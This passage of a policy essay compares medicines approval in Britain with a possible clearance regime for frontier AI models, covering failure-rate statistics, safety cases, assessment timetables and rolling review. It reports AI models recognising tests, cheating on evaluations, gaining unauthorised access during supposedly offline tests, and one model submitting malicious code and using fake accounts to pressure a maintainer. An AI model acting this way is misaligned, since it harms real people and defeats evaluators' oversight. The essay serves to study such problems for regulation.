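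For lecanemab's 900 or so trial patients, this gives the figure of one in 300 mentioned earlier. For 21,720 vaccinated people, it gives about one in 7,240. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the trial has ruled out rates much above that, but it could easily have missed rarer harms. A harm affecting one in 7,240 would strike about 5,500 people out of 40 million. The blood clots that followed AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine were rarer still, and doctors recognised them only after millions of people had received it.

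Even this bound is optimistic for many harms, because it works best for something so unusual that a single case would stand out. Some people in both groups will have heart attacks anyway, for example, so researchers have to detect a small excess in the vaccinated group.

### The same arithmetic for an AI model

Suppose a developer sends its model 21,720 test prompts and gets no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 7,240. If the model received a billion requests a day, about 138,000 of them would get dangerous answers at that rate.

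A developer can add tests much more easily than a drug company can. Recruiting another 20,000 volunteers takes months and a great deal of money, while a developer can run prompts automatically overnight and use another model to grade most of the answers. With ten million clean results, the bound would fall to about 300 failures a day. Getting it below one a day would take about three billion, which could be feasible for a company that already handles a billion requests a day.

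The calculation assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. That may be roughly true for accidental failures, such as bad advice about mixing medicines, if the developer draws its tests from real conversations, but it is badly wrong for deliberate misuse.

Suppose a model's safeguards fail for only one phrasing in a million. A random test of 21,720 prompts would miss the weakness about 98% of the time. But people who want the forbidden answer can search for a phrasing that works, using software to try one variation after another and learn from each refusal, whereas patients in a vaccine trial do not search for the circumstances in which the vaccine does most harm. Anyone who finds such a phrasing can reuse it and post it online. Because every copy of a hosted model has the same weights, the phrasing will probably work for everyone until the developer fixes the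 weakness. The failure rate among people who want to misuse the model could then be close to 100%, whatever the rate was in the test.

A regulator would therefore need to know how much effort it takes to find a failure, which an average failure rate would not reveal. AISI, which employs experts to attack models, reported in late 2025 that the time they needed to find a general method of getting past one set of biological safeguards had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. That is progress, though seven hours is not long for a determined criminal. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that defeats even the best-defended systems, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*, so a measurement of effort can become outdated as soon as someone invents a better attack.

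### What a developer could submit

No law prescribes an application for clearing AI models, but each part of a medicine's application has a possible counterpart, suggested in the right-hand column below.

| Part of a medicine's application | What assessors learn from it | Possible evidence for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether the product on sale matches the one in the trial | A fingerprint of the weights, and a record of the filters, tools and instructions around them |
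| Laboratory and animal studies | What hazards to expect before people take it | Dangerous-capability evaluations in a sealed environment |
| Trials: efficacy | Whether it works for the stated use | No settled equivalent |
| Trials: safety | What harm it does to the people who take it | Attacks on the safeguards, tests of the model's own conduct, and a limited release |
| Risk management plan | How the company will handle the remaining risks | Plans for monitoring, limiting and withdrawing access |
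| Overall assessment | Why the benefits outweigh the risks | A safety case |

Dangerous-capability evaluations are the most developed of these. In capture the flag, a common cybersecurity test, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI also runs longer simulations of an entire attack, and in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them. Researchers can run something much like a drug trial to find out whether a model helps people. They randomly assign novices to work with the model or with ordinary internet search, then compare how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Such a trial takes weeks, and the developer may have a stronger model by the time the results are in.

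Success in these tests is good evidence that a model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. UK AISI found that giving agents more computation while they work changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A test with a small computing budget is a bit like a toxicity study at a low dose, so a regulator would have to require a budget at least as large as a well-funded attacker could afford.

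Safeguard tests check whether the protections hold when skilled people try to get round them. For open-weight models, the testers must also be allowed to retrain the model, since users will be able to. In October 2026 the institute examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training.

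The applicant would tie its evidence together in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting. It starts with a claim, for example that releasing a model through a website will not noticeably increase successful attacks on hospital networks. The developer then has to justify the claim. It might argue that the model cannot carry out such attacks, that it can but safeguards will stop people using it that way, or that it will not carry them out on its own initiative. AISI has published a template for the argument from inability and a worked example for safeguards. As models get better at hacking, developers can no longer argue inability and have to rely on the other two arguments, which are harder to test.

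Britain has long experience of safety cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain began requiring one for offshore installations, and the operator cannot start work until the regulator accepts it. But in 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, less than two years after contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft. The official review found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had treated the safety case as paperwork. A company arguing for its own product has the same temptation, so assessors would need the time and expertise to look for what the argument leaves out.

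### Models that recognise a test

Drug trials use blinding because people may behave differently if they know who got the drug. AI evaluators also have to worry about the product itself, because a model, unlike a drug, may pick up clues that it is in a test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect the laboratory emissions test and cut their emissions during it. On the road, some of them produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. American researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust from moving cars. An AI model can also learn to recognise tests, even if nobody intends it to.

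The clues can be hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting an AI agent inside a closed test environment on its own research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer by a route the testers did not intend, its score may not measure what they meant to test.

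Models' ability to recognise tests most weakens tests of whether a model *will* misbehave, as opposed to whether it can. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but some of the models could tell a test from real use when asked. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that evaluations of this kind are still at an early stage and might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of succeeding.

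The institute's own accident in July 2026 showed the reverse problem, in which a model treats real people as part of a test. AISI had given models open internet access and turned off some safety filters to see the most they could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

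Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to test whether the model had made an honest mistake about what was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in a simulation.

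Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in these tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. The answer could determine whether a model is approved, because an improvement from training should last after release, while one from test awareness might disappear as soon as the model is doing real work.

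A regulator could respond by making tests more realistic, examining the model's internal workings for signs that it has recognised them, and comparing test results with records from a limited release, much as the researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. It would need the raw records for this, because a company's own summary can be wrong even when the company is trying to be thorough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during supposedly offline tests. While preparing material for the outside evaluator METR, the company came across transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

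These measures would reduce the doubt but not remove it, so the burden of proof would matter more for AI than it does for medicines. Under regulation 58, a developer that could not show why its model behaved well would fail. Applying this rule strictly might block every frontier model until testing methods improved. If assessors relaxed the rule enough to approve most models, they would need to say openly which doubts they were accepting.

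### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue in *An FDA for AI?* that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI may not yet meet. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing tied to a veto. A company has to carry out a minimum set of experiments, and the regulator uses the results to decide what the company may do next. Because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the company would, the company tests more than it otherwise might. Drug companies also make more profit from new products than from old ones, so they have reason to stay on good terms with an agency whose approval they will need again.

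The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug regulator deals mainly with a molecule that stays the same from one patient to the next, so it can combine evidence from thousands of people who took it. Companies along the supply chain can alter an AI model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, and either may change its risks. This makes it unclear when an altered model becomes a new product, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. A fingerprint of the weights would show whether they had changed, but not whether the change mattered. An authorisation could partly solve this by covering the whole combination of weights, tools, filters and computing limits. The developer of a hosted model could keep to that combination, but nobody could hold the users of an open-weight model to it.

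Carpenter and Ezell put even more weight on uncertainty. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, how to detect the damage, and roughly how often it leads to a transplant or death. AI evaluators may be able to name a possible harm without being able to estimate its probability, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Worse, they may fail to think of the harm at all, because testers who attack a model tend to try scenarios people have already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests American regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell still warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because somebody can describe a horrific outcome.

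This objection is weaker against a regulator that assesses a published list of harms, such as attacks on computer networks or help with biological weapons, and admits that the list is incomplete than against one that promises to find a model safe in general. Medicines regulation developed partly in this way. Tests for damage to unborn babies became routine because of thalidomide, and each later disaster has added to what assessors look for. But adding harms to the list after disasters is tolerable only if the disasters are small enough to learn from, and the authors acknowledge that the worst risks from AI might not allow that.

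They also point out that a drug's side effects mostly affect only the patient, whereas harm involving an AI model may spread to other people and countries. They conclude that common minimum standards across countries would matter far more for AI than for medicines. This spread is also a problem for the statistics, because the rule of three assumes that each patient's outcome is independent, while one newly discovered weakness in a model can affect millions of conversations in the same afternoon.

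A minimum set of tests is useful only if the regulator can tell whether the company has done them. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, research funders and registration with the regulator. An AI company can train or test a model without outsiders noticing. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to finish the studies they promise. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further studies. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data-centre operators may be able to detect it, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

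Carpenter and Ezell still do not rule out approval for AI. The United States took decades to build its system for drugs. A 1906 Act let the federal government remove products from the market but not block new drugs before sale. The government added review before sale in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics developed enough to support them. Carpenter and Ezell think lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting, could similarly produce the knowledge a later approval system would need, while researchers work towards standard tests.

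Later evidence partly supports both their pessimism and their hope. Evaluators have learned a lot about measuring models' capabilities, especially in cybersecurity, but they have also found that models can easily disrupt tests. Government testing bodies were still working out common best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. For now, a regulator could ask for proof about specified capabilities with some confidence, but would have much less confidence in asking for proof about a model's conduct.

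### What would count as a benefit

Every approach so far has left out the half of the regulation 58 test that requires an applicant to show a benefit. A drug company has to show this for one stated use, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its most valuable use will be.

The developer could nominate particular uses and run trials of them, for example to see whether a model helps doctors reach the right diagnosis. This would suit a version sold only to hospitals. But such trials would cover a tiny fraction of what people do with a generally released model, and a good result for diagnosis would be a weak reason to accept a risk from hacking.

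Regulators could also drop efficacy and consider only risk. Officials would then not have to judge whether a chatbot is worthwhile, which customers can mostly decide for themselves. But with no benefit to weigh against the risk, regulators would need a fixed limit on it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used such limits for industrial hazards, treating a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that any member of the public should face, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

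As a middle course, the regulator could ask what the new model adds to those already available. The public loses little by waiting for a safer version of the new model if a cleared one writes software nearly as well, but loses more if the new model is much better at finding treatments for disease. However, people often discover valuable uses only after release, so an estimate of the benefits made beforehand would tend to be too low.

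In cybersecurity, the benefit and the risk can come from the same ability. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software could help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it, so much depends on who gets access and when. AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use advanced AI. A regulator could clear a model for vetted defenders some months before the general public, which would resemble authorising a drug for the patients most likely to benefit. This would achieve much less if an open-weight model with the same ability was already available.

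With an AI model, the people who benefit may also be different from the people who bear the risk. A patient who takes lecanemab accepts a chance of brain swelling for a chance of slower decline, but someone whose hospital appointment is cancelled because of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Regulation 58 allows the MHRA to weigh benefits to patients against risks to the public, but it seldom has to base a decision on that trade-off, whereas an AI regulator would regularly have to.

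### Who would set the acceptable risk

Medicines law sets no numerical threshold for how much benefit justifies how much harm. MHRA officials can judge each case without much public argument because doctors and patients broadly agree about what counts as getting better or worse, and because officials can use comparable drugs as a starting point.

There is no such agreement about AI. Developers mostly set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's view is that the government should decide, and there is a good case for this when the risk falls on people who did not choose it. But ministers are poorly placed to judge a safety case and would come under heavy pressure over individual products. Parliament or ministers could instead set the limits in advance and leave specialists to decide whether a model met them, with advice from an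 independent committee like the CHM.

Those limits would have to be testable. A rule that a model must have less than a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe would be impractical to test, because by the rule of three it would take three million years of operation without a catastrophe to demonstrate compliance. A more practical limit, which evaluators could check, might be that a skilled team with a stated budget, several weeks and full access to the model's tools cannot get it to complete a specified attack. Ministers would still have to decide how large a budget and how many weeks were enough, and defend that choice if a better-funded attacker succeeded.

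## How long assessment takes

Under regulation 58 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, the licensing authority must "take all reasonable steps" to decide on an application within 210 days. The clock pauses when the authority asks the company for more information or an explanation, and resumes when the company provides it. Because of these pauses, known as clock-stops, a drug can spend well over a year in assessment without the MHRA missing its limit.

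Regulation 58 sets no penalty if the authority misses the time limit. It also doesn't treat a late decision as approval, so a medicine stays illegal to sell until the authority approves it.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Each time Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, told the company applying to sell thalidomide that its evidence was incomplete, the 60 days started again. A busier reviewer could have let the drug through by not responding in time. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

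### From submission to a decision

The MHRA's *National assessment procedure for medicines* sets out the timetable for innovative medicines, which include new active substances, vaccines and other biological products. The company gives the agency at least three months' notice of when it plans to apply, then submits its application by one of the monthly deadlines. Staff check that the application is complete (validation), and the assessment clock normally starts 21 days after the deadline. If anything is still missing by then, the application waits for the next month's start date.

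The deadlines are monthly so that assessors can consult the CHM. The committee meets on Day 83, and by Day 90 the MHRA sends the company a single list of questions about the whole application. The list may include "major objections", problems that would rule out authorisation if unresolved. The clock then stops, and the company has up to six months to answer, though the MHRA can allow longer in exceptional cases. The company can meet the assessors to clarify the questions. If it doesn't send a complete reply in time, the MHRA tells the company that it proposes to refuse the application.

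After the applicant replies, the assessors have 60 more days, until Day 150. If the answers settle everything, they carry out final checks and authorise the medicine. If minor issues remain, they send a second list of questions and stop the clock again, this time for up to three months. They can send a third list on the same terms. The MHRA aims to finish by Day 210, so the 150-day timetable is for applications that need only one round of questions.

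### When the CHM objects

If major objections remain at Day 150, the CHM sends the company a letter instead of a second list. The letter gives the committee's provisional opinion that it may be unable to recommend authorisation, with its reasons. The company has 28 days to say whether it wants to respond in writing or at a hearing. It then has six months to make its case, and the clock stays stopped until it does.

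The CHM then gives its final advice, which the licensing authority must take into account but does not have to follow. If the authority wants to refuse even though the committee raised no objection, the authority must give the company its reasons and a chance to respond.

A company that is refused approval after contesting the CHM's objections has 28 days to ask for a *Review upon oral representations*, a further hearing under Schedule 5 of the Regulations. A company that never answered the objections has no such right if the refusal follows the committee's advice. The MHRA publishes a report on each refusal once any appeal is over, but not if the company withdraws its application before the decision. A company that expects a refusal can therefore withdraw to avoid a public account of what was wrong with its drug. An AI regulator might want to publish reports on withdrawn applications too,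 because other developers could learn from them.

The drug stays off the market during these hearings, so the company has no reason to prolong them, as it might if the drug were already on sale.

### Two calendars

The MHRA's *Submission and assessment timetables for innovative medicines applications* (2026) shows how long a smooth application takes. If a company met the deadline of 9 January 2026, the clock started on 30 January and the first questions were due by 30 April. If the company answered by the 5 June deadline, the clock restarted on 8 June and reached Day 150 on 6 August, about seven months after the January deadline. That total includes five weeks for the company to write its answers. A company that missed the June deadline by a day would have had to wait for the one on 3 July, which would have moved Day 150 to 3 September.

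A slow applicant could take the full six months for its first reply and three months for each of the next two. The 21 days before assessment starts, the MHRA's 210 days and 365 days of clock-stops add up to 596 days, or nearly 20 months. A company that applied on the same day in January 2026 would get its answer in late August 2027. The company's replies account for about 60% of that time.

An objection from the CHM could extend this to almost two years. The company would have 28 days and then six months to respond to the committee, instead of the three months for a second list, and might still face a last round of minor questions. A review of a refusal would add more time. Companies have good reason to move faster, since they cannot sell the drug while they wait.

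### Whether the MHRA meets its limits

A few years ago the MHRA often missed its time limits. It had offered a 150-day assessment for high-quality applications since the end of 2020, but Taylor (2023), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that national applications took a median of more than 200 days in the year to May 2023.

Established medicines, which are mostly copies or new versions of existing drugs, had the worst delays. Decisions on them took an average of 333 days in January 2024, down from 496 the month before, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA approvals miss targets by more than 100 days, data show*. On 4 January, 1,167 product licences were past the 210-day limit. The generic manufacturers' trade body said some licences that should have taken a year were taking two or more. Missing the limit did not make a medicine legal to sell, so patients and the health service went without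 the extra products.

The MHRA brought in more staff, and in March 2024 it began refusing incomplete applications early instead of spending months chasing missing information. According to its *Business plan*, it was licensing medicines on time again from September 2024. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *MHRA touts uptick in approvals in 2025-2026 annual report* that the agency assessed all national licence applications on time that year and approved 39 new drugs.

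The latest figures are also good. The MHRA's *Quarter 1 2026-27* (2026) reports a median of 196 days for established medicines between April and June, with a range of 50 to 210. New active substances took a median of 162 days, with a range of 157 to 167, so none was authorised within 150 days.

For September, the MHRA (2026) reports median times of 200 days for established medicines and 86 days for new active substances, with every decision on time. The 86-day figure should be read cautiously because it is shorter than the standard first stage, and the agency decides on so few new active substances each month that one or two unusual applications can shift the median substantially.

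Beach (2026), an MHRA director, told companies in August that confidence in the agency's predictability was increasing demand, and asked them for better forecasts of what they planned to submit. The agency expects the extra work to raise its median assessment times, and the median for established medicines is only ten days below the limit.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Half of the September decisions on established medicines took 200 days or more, so many must have come shortly before the limit. That may only mean that managers schedule work to finish on time. But there is a long-running dispute in the United States about whether regulators facing a deadline approve drugs they should have reviewed for longer.

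In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster reviews. The agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, later ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later wrote about approval for AI, published a study of these deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline were later withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

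The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, also said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, approval near a deadline would be weak evidence that anyone had rushed.

That July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings, but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The gap was still large, but those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few disputed classifications could change the result substantially. The two sides also seemed to disagree about which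 approvals were near a deadline, since Carpenter's first group was only 28% of the total.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer run of data and showed fairly clearly that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. After the agency adopted a six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before the deadlines. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and nearly seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The researchers suspected that the damage came at the end of the process, when officials should have been settling label warnings and risk-management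 plans.

Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli also disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said that the analysis contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link with safety was "neither robust nor statistically significant". One problem for any study of this kind is that a difficult drug is likely both to take longer to review and to cause trouble later, even if nobody hurries.

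Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this problem by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. They found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times are linked to more hospitalisations and deaths. This isn't conclusive either, because regulators could still be choosing which drugs to finish before a holiday. Together, the studies show that deadlines make approvals bunch up and give some reason to suspect that the bunching does harm, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

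The suspicion is enough to influence how a deadline for AI models is designed. An assessor who still has a serious doubt on the last day should be able to stop the clock and ask about it, as the MHRA can, rather than choose between approving the model and missing a target. But officials could also use clock-stops to make a slow service look punctual. Developers and MPs could detect this if the regulator published the total time from submission to decision alongside the time on the clock. The regulator should also settle early who may use the model and how the developer will monitor it, since those are the nearest equivalents of the warnings on a drug's label.

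### The pace of AI releases

Frontier developers release models much faster than the MHRA assesses drugs. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. Most of these gaps were between two and three months. On the MHRA's timetable for medicines, a model submitted in January would be cleared in August if nothing delayed the assessment. By then, its developer would probably have at least one better model waiting.

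A seven-month assessment would not reduce the number of releases if the regulator could assess several models at once. If a developer submitted a model every ten weeks and each took 30 weeks, it would have three under assessment at any time. Five such developers would submit about 26 models a year, fewer than the 39 new drugs the MHRA approved in 2025–26. But every model would reach the public 30 weeks late. Some would have better safeguards than the models people were using in the meantime, so the delay would also have a safety drawback.

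Outside evaluators have had far less time to test AI models than the MHRA takes to assess medicines. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, but was now giving some testers only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. An American executive order of June 2026 called for voluntary government access to models up to 30 days before release, a third of the time the MHRA allows itself to send its first questions.

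The MHRA takes months to check a medicine's test results, even though the drug company has already spent years on its own testing. AI developers also run their own tests throughout training, but that alone doesn't make the comparison unfair to them.

### Which steps could be faster for AI

Most of the waiting that biology requires happens before a drug company applies for approval. Lecanemab's trial, for example, took 18 months because Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, which no regulator could have changed. Biology can also delay the company's replies to the regulator during assessment, for example if the company has to store more batches to see how long they last. Few AI tests involve such waits, apart from trials with human novices.

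Other delays come from paperwork and scheduling. The table shows how much time an AI regulator might save at each step. The last column is a judgement about AI and is not based on existing law.

| Step for a medicine | Time allowed | What takes the time | Scope for saving time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and start | 21 days | Completeness checks and a fixed start date | Large: software could do most checks in minutes |
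| First assessment | 90 days | Reading the evidence, consulting the CHM and writing questions | Some: more staff could work in parallel |
| First reply | Up to 6 months | Explanations and sometimes new data | Large, unless the answer needs a new trial |
| Second assessment | 60 days | Judging whether the answers are good enough | Small |
| Response to a CHM objection | 28 days plus up to 6 months | Preparing a case for the committee | Some, but the company still needs a fair hearing |

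The length of the first assessment is the hardest to estimate. Extra staff could divide up the transcripts and run separate attacks on the safeguards at the same time. Assessors could also use AI models to search the records, although they would have to check the results, and a model from the same family as the applicant's might miss the same things the applicant did. But much of the work has to happen in order. Testers use the weak spots they find to plan their next attacks, and assessors have to notice an assumption the applicant has made before they can question it.

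A regulator might allow two days for validation, 30 for the first assessment, 14 for the developer's reply and 20 to assess that reply. These figures are guesses and don't allow for a second round of questions. The total of 66 days would roughly match the shorter gaps between releases, so a model would reach the public at about the time its successor was ready for assessment. Sixty-six days is also only slightly longer than the two months testers took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities. A timetable this short would be easier to defend for a small update to a cleared model than for a model with new capabilities.

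An AI developer might respond quickly to the assessors' questions by retraining the model, which would change the product under assessment. The regulator would therefore need rules for how much testing to repeat. A new filter might require only new attempts to bypass the safeguards, whereas a change to the weights could require another round of capability tests. Without such rules, a developer could fix the one fault the assessors had found, introduce another, and get clearance for a model that nobody had fully examined.

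## Reviewing evidence before the application is complete

By the time a drug's last big trial ends, the company has usually had its animal results for years and has worked out how to make the drug in quantity. Under the standard procedure, the MHRA starts assessing this evidence only when the trial results are ready too. Rolling review lets the company submit the parts it has finished while it waits for the rest.

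### How a rolling review works

According to the MHRA's *Rolling review for marketing authorisation applications*, a company can use the route for a new active substance with a full application, or for a biosimilar, a close copy of a biological medicine such as an antibody. It can send its evidence on manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and trials either together or in separate parts. The MHRA's *Guidance note on new assessment routes* says the agency expects each part to be nearly complete, so that assessors do not have to review it several times.

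The assessors take up to 60 days to review each part and may consult the CHM or outside specialists. They then send the company a summary of their findings, and the company can correct any problems before its final application. If the assessors think its tests for impurities are too weak, for example, the company can repeat them while the trial is still running. Under the standard procedure, it might not hear of the problem until months into the assessment, long after the trial has finished.

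The final application contains everything, including updated versions of the parts already assessed and a plan for managing the drug's risks. It may be the first to include the main trial results. The assessors have 60 days to send questions, and the clock then stops until the company replies. The company can discuss the questions with them within 30 days. After the reply, the assessors have 40 more days, so they should reach a decision by Day 100, compared with Day 150 for a standard application that goes smoothly.

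The 50 days are saved by doing work earlier, and the assessors may do more work in total. If a company submits its manufacturing and animal evidence separately, the timetable allows 60 days to review each and 100 days for the final phase. That adds up to 220 days, although the two early reviews can overlap. The company pays a fee for each phase. Many drugs fail in their last trial, which largely wastes the early review work.

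Rolling review does not lower the evidence standard in regulation 58 or let the company sell the drug before it is approved. A favourable summary on manufacturing is not a partial approval, because the licensing authority has to judge the whole application, and a perfectly made drug may still not work.

### The Pfizer/BioNTech review

The MHRA's best-known rolling review, of the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine, came before it opened the route to ordinary medicines. The agency began reviewing data at the start of October 2020 and announced its decision on 2 December. June Raine, then its chief executive, said preparations had begun in June. The table shows the review alongside the trial, using the dates of expert advice from the MHRA's assessment report.

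| Date in 2020 | Trial and company | MHRA, advisers and government |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Main trial starts | Preparations under way |
| 11 September | Trial recruiting | Expert group advises the CHM on what authorisation would require |
| Early October | Company submits early data | Rolling review starts |
| 8 and 27 October | Trial counting cases | Expert group advises again |
| 9 November | Interim result, based on 94 cases | Review continues |
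| 17 November | Final analysis nearly ready | Health department requests temporary authorisation |
| 18 November | Final result, based on 170 cases | Last stage of review |
| 28 and 30 November | Follow-up of volunteers continues | Expert group gives its last advice |
| 1 December | Follow-up continues | MHRA authorises temporary supply |

The expert group had given three of its five rounds of advice before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Its manufacturing specialists also held a separate meeting with Pfizer and BioNTech about production. The agency finished its review only 13 days after the final result came out.

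On 1 December, assessors were still reviewing information about where the vaccine might travel in the body after injection, and the company was validating its full-scale manufacturing process. A temporary authorisation let the MHRA impose conditions and approve the vaccine batch by batch, so part of the speed came from leaving some questions for later.

### What made the review fast

The ordinary timetables give a rough estimate of how much time the overlap saved. If the company had submitted everything on 18 November, a 150-day assessment without clock-stops would have ended on 17 April 2021, and the 100-day final phase of a rolling review would have ended on 26 February. The MHRA authorised the vaccine 137 days before the April date, and overlap would normally account for only about 50 of those days. That is consistent with the assessors' actual head start of about seven weeks.

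The other 87 days came from extra staff, priority over other work and a willingness to leave some questions for later, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. The expert group gave its fourth round of advice on a Saturday and its last on the following Monday, whereas an ordinary applicant has to wait for the CHM's monthly meetings. The European Medicines Agency also used a rolling review, which it started on 6 October, and the EU authorised the vaccine on 21 December. Reviewing evidence early therefore doesn't fully explain why Britain was first, although the EU was granting a fuller licence.

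The speed of the trial saved far more time, and the regulator had little to do with that. Covid-19 was spreading so widely that the researchers recorded 170 cases less than four months after the first volunteer joined. If infection had been a tenth as common, they would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long.

The MHRA also reviewed the AstraZeneca and Moderna vaccines in instalments. But an AI regulator that copied rolling review without the emergency staffing should expect to save closer to 50 days than 137.

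### What a regulator could check during training

Developers train a frontier model for months and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. A regulator could start its review well before the last checkpoint.

Security is the easiest part to review early, because it depends more on the company than on any one model. It includes how the company protects its weights from theft, isolates models during tests and monitors what they do on its computers. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed companies rather than individual models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and designed the exercise to run periodically instead of at each release. A British regulator could do the same once a year and use the result for every model a company submitted that year, much as the MHRA can inspect a factory that makes several medicines.

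The regulator and the developer could also agree in advance which tests to run, how much computing power to give the model and what results would show that it is too dangerous to release. Pfizer's researchers had to fix their definition of a Covid-19 case before they saw the results, so they could not choose one afterwards that made the vaccine look more effective. An agreed plan would also restrain the regulator, which might otherwise accept worse results from a model that ministers were eager to have released.

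Capability tests on a checkpoint give one-sided evidence. If the checkpoint can already break into a simulated company network, the finished model very probably can too, and the developer learns early that it will need strong safeguards. If the checkpoint can't, another month of training may change that. Early safeguard tests are even less informative, because later training can weaken or strengthen a model's refusals, and the developer may not have built the filters yet.

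The MHRA could apply the vaccine trial's results to later batches because the product had stayed essentially the same, whereas AI developers keep training a model in order to change it. A regulator could run the same short set of tests on the old and new versions and repeat the full set if the scores differed by more than an agreed amount, but the short set might miss an important change.

Most capability tests, the attacks on the safeguards and the weighing of benefits against risks would have to wait until the model is finished and its tools and filters are in place. These parts of the assessment probably take the most time, so early review might shorten the final wait less for AI than it does for medicines.

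The better reason for starting early is that assessors would see things a test of the finished model cannot show. In June, METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the length of software task it could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

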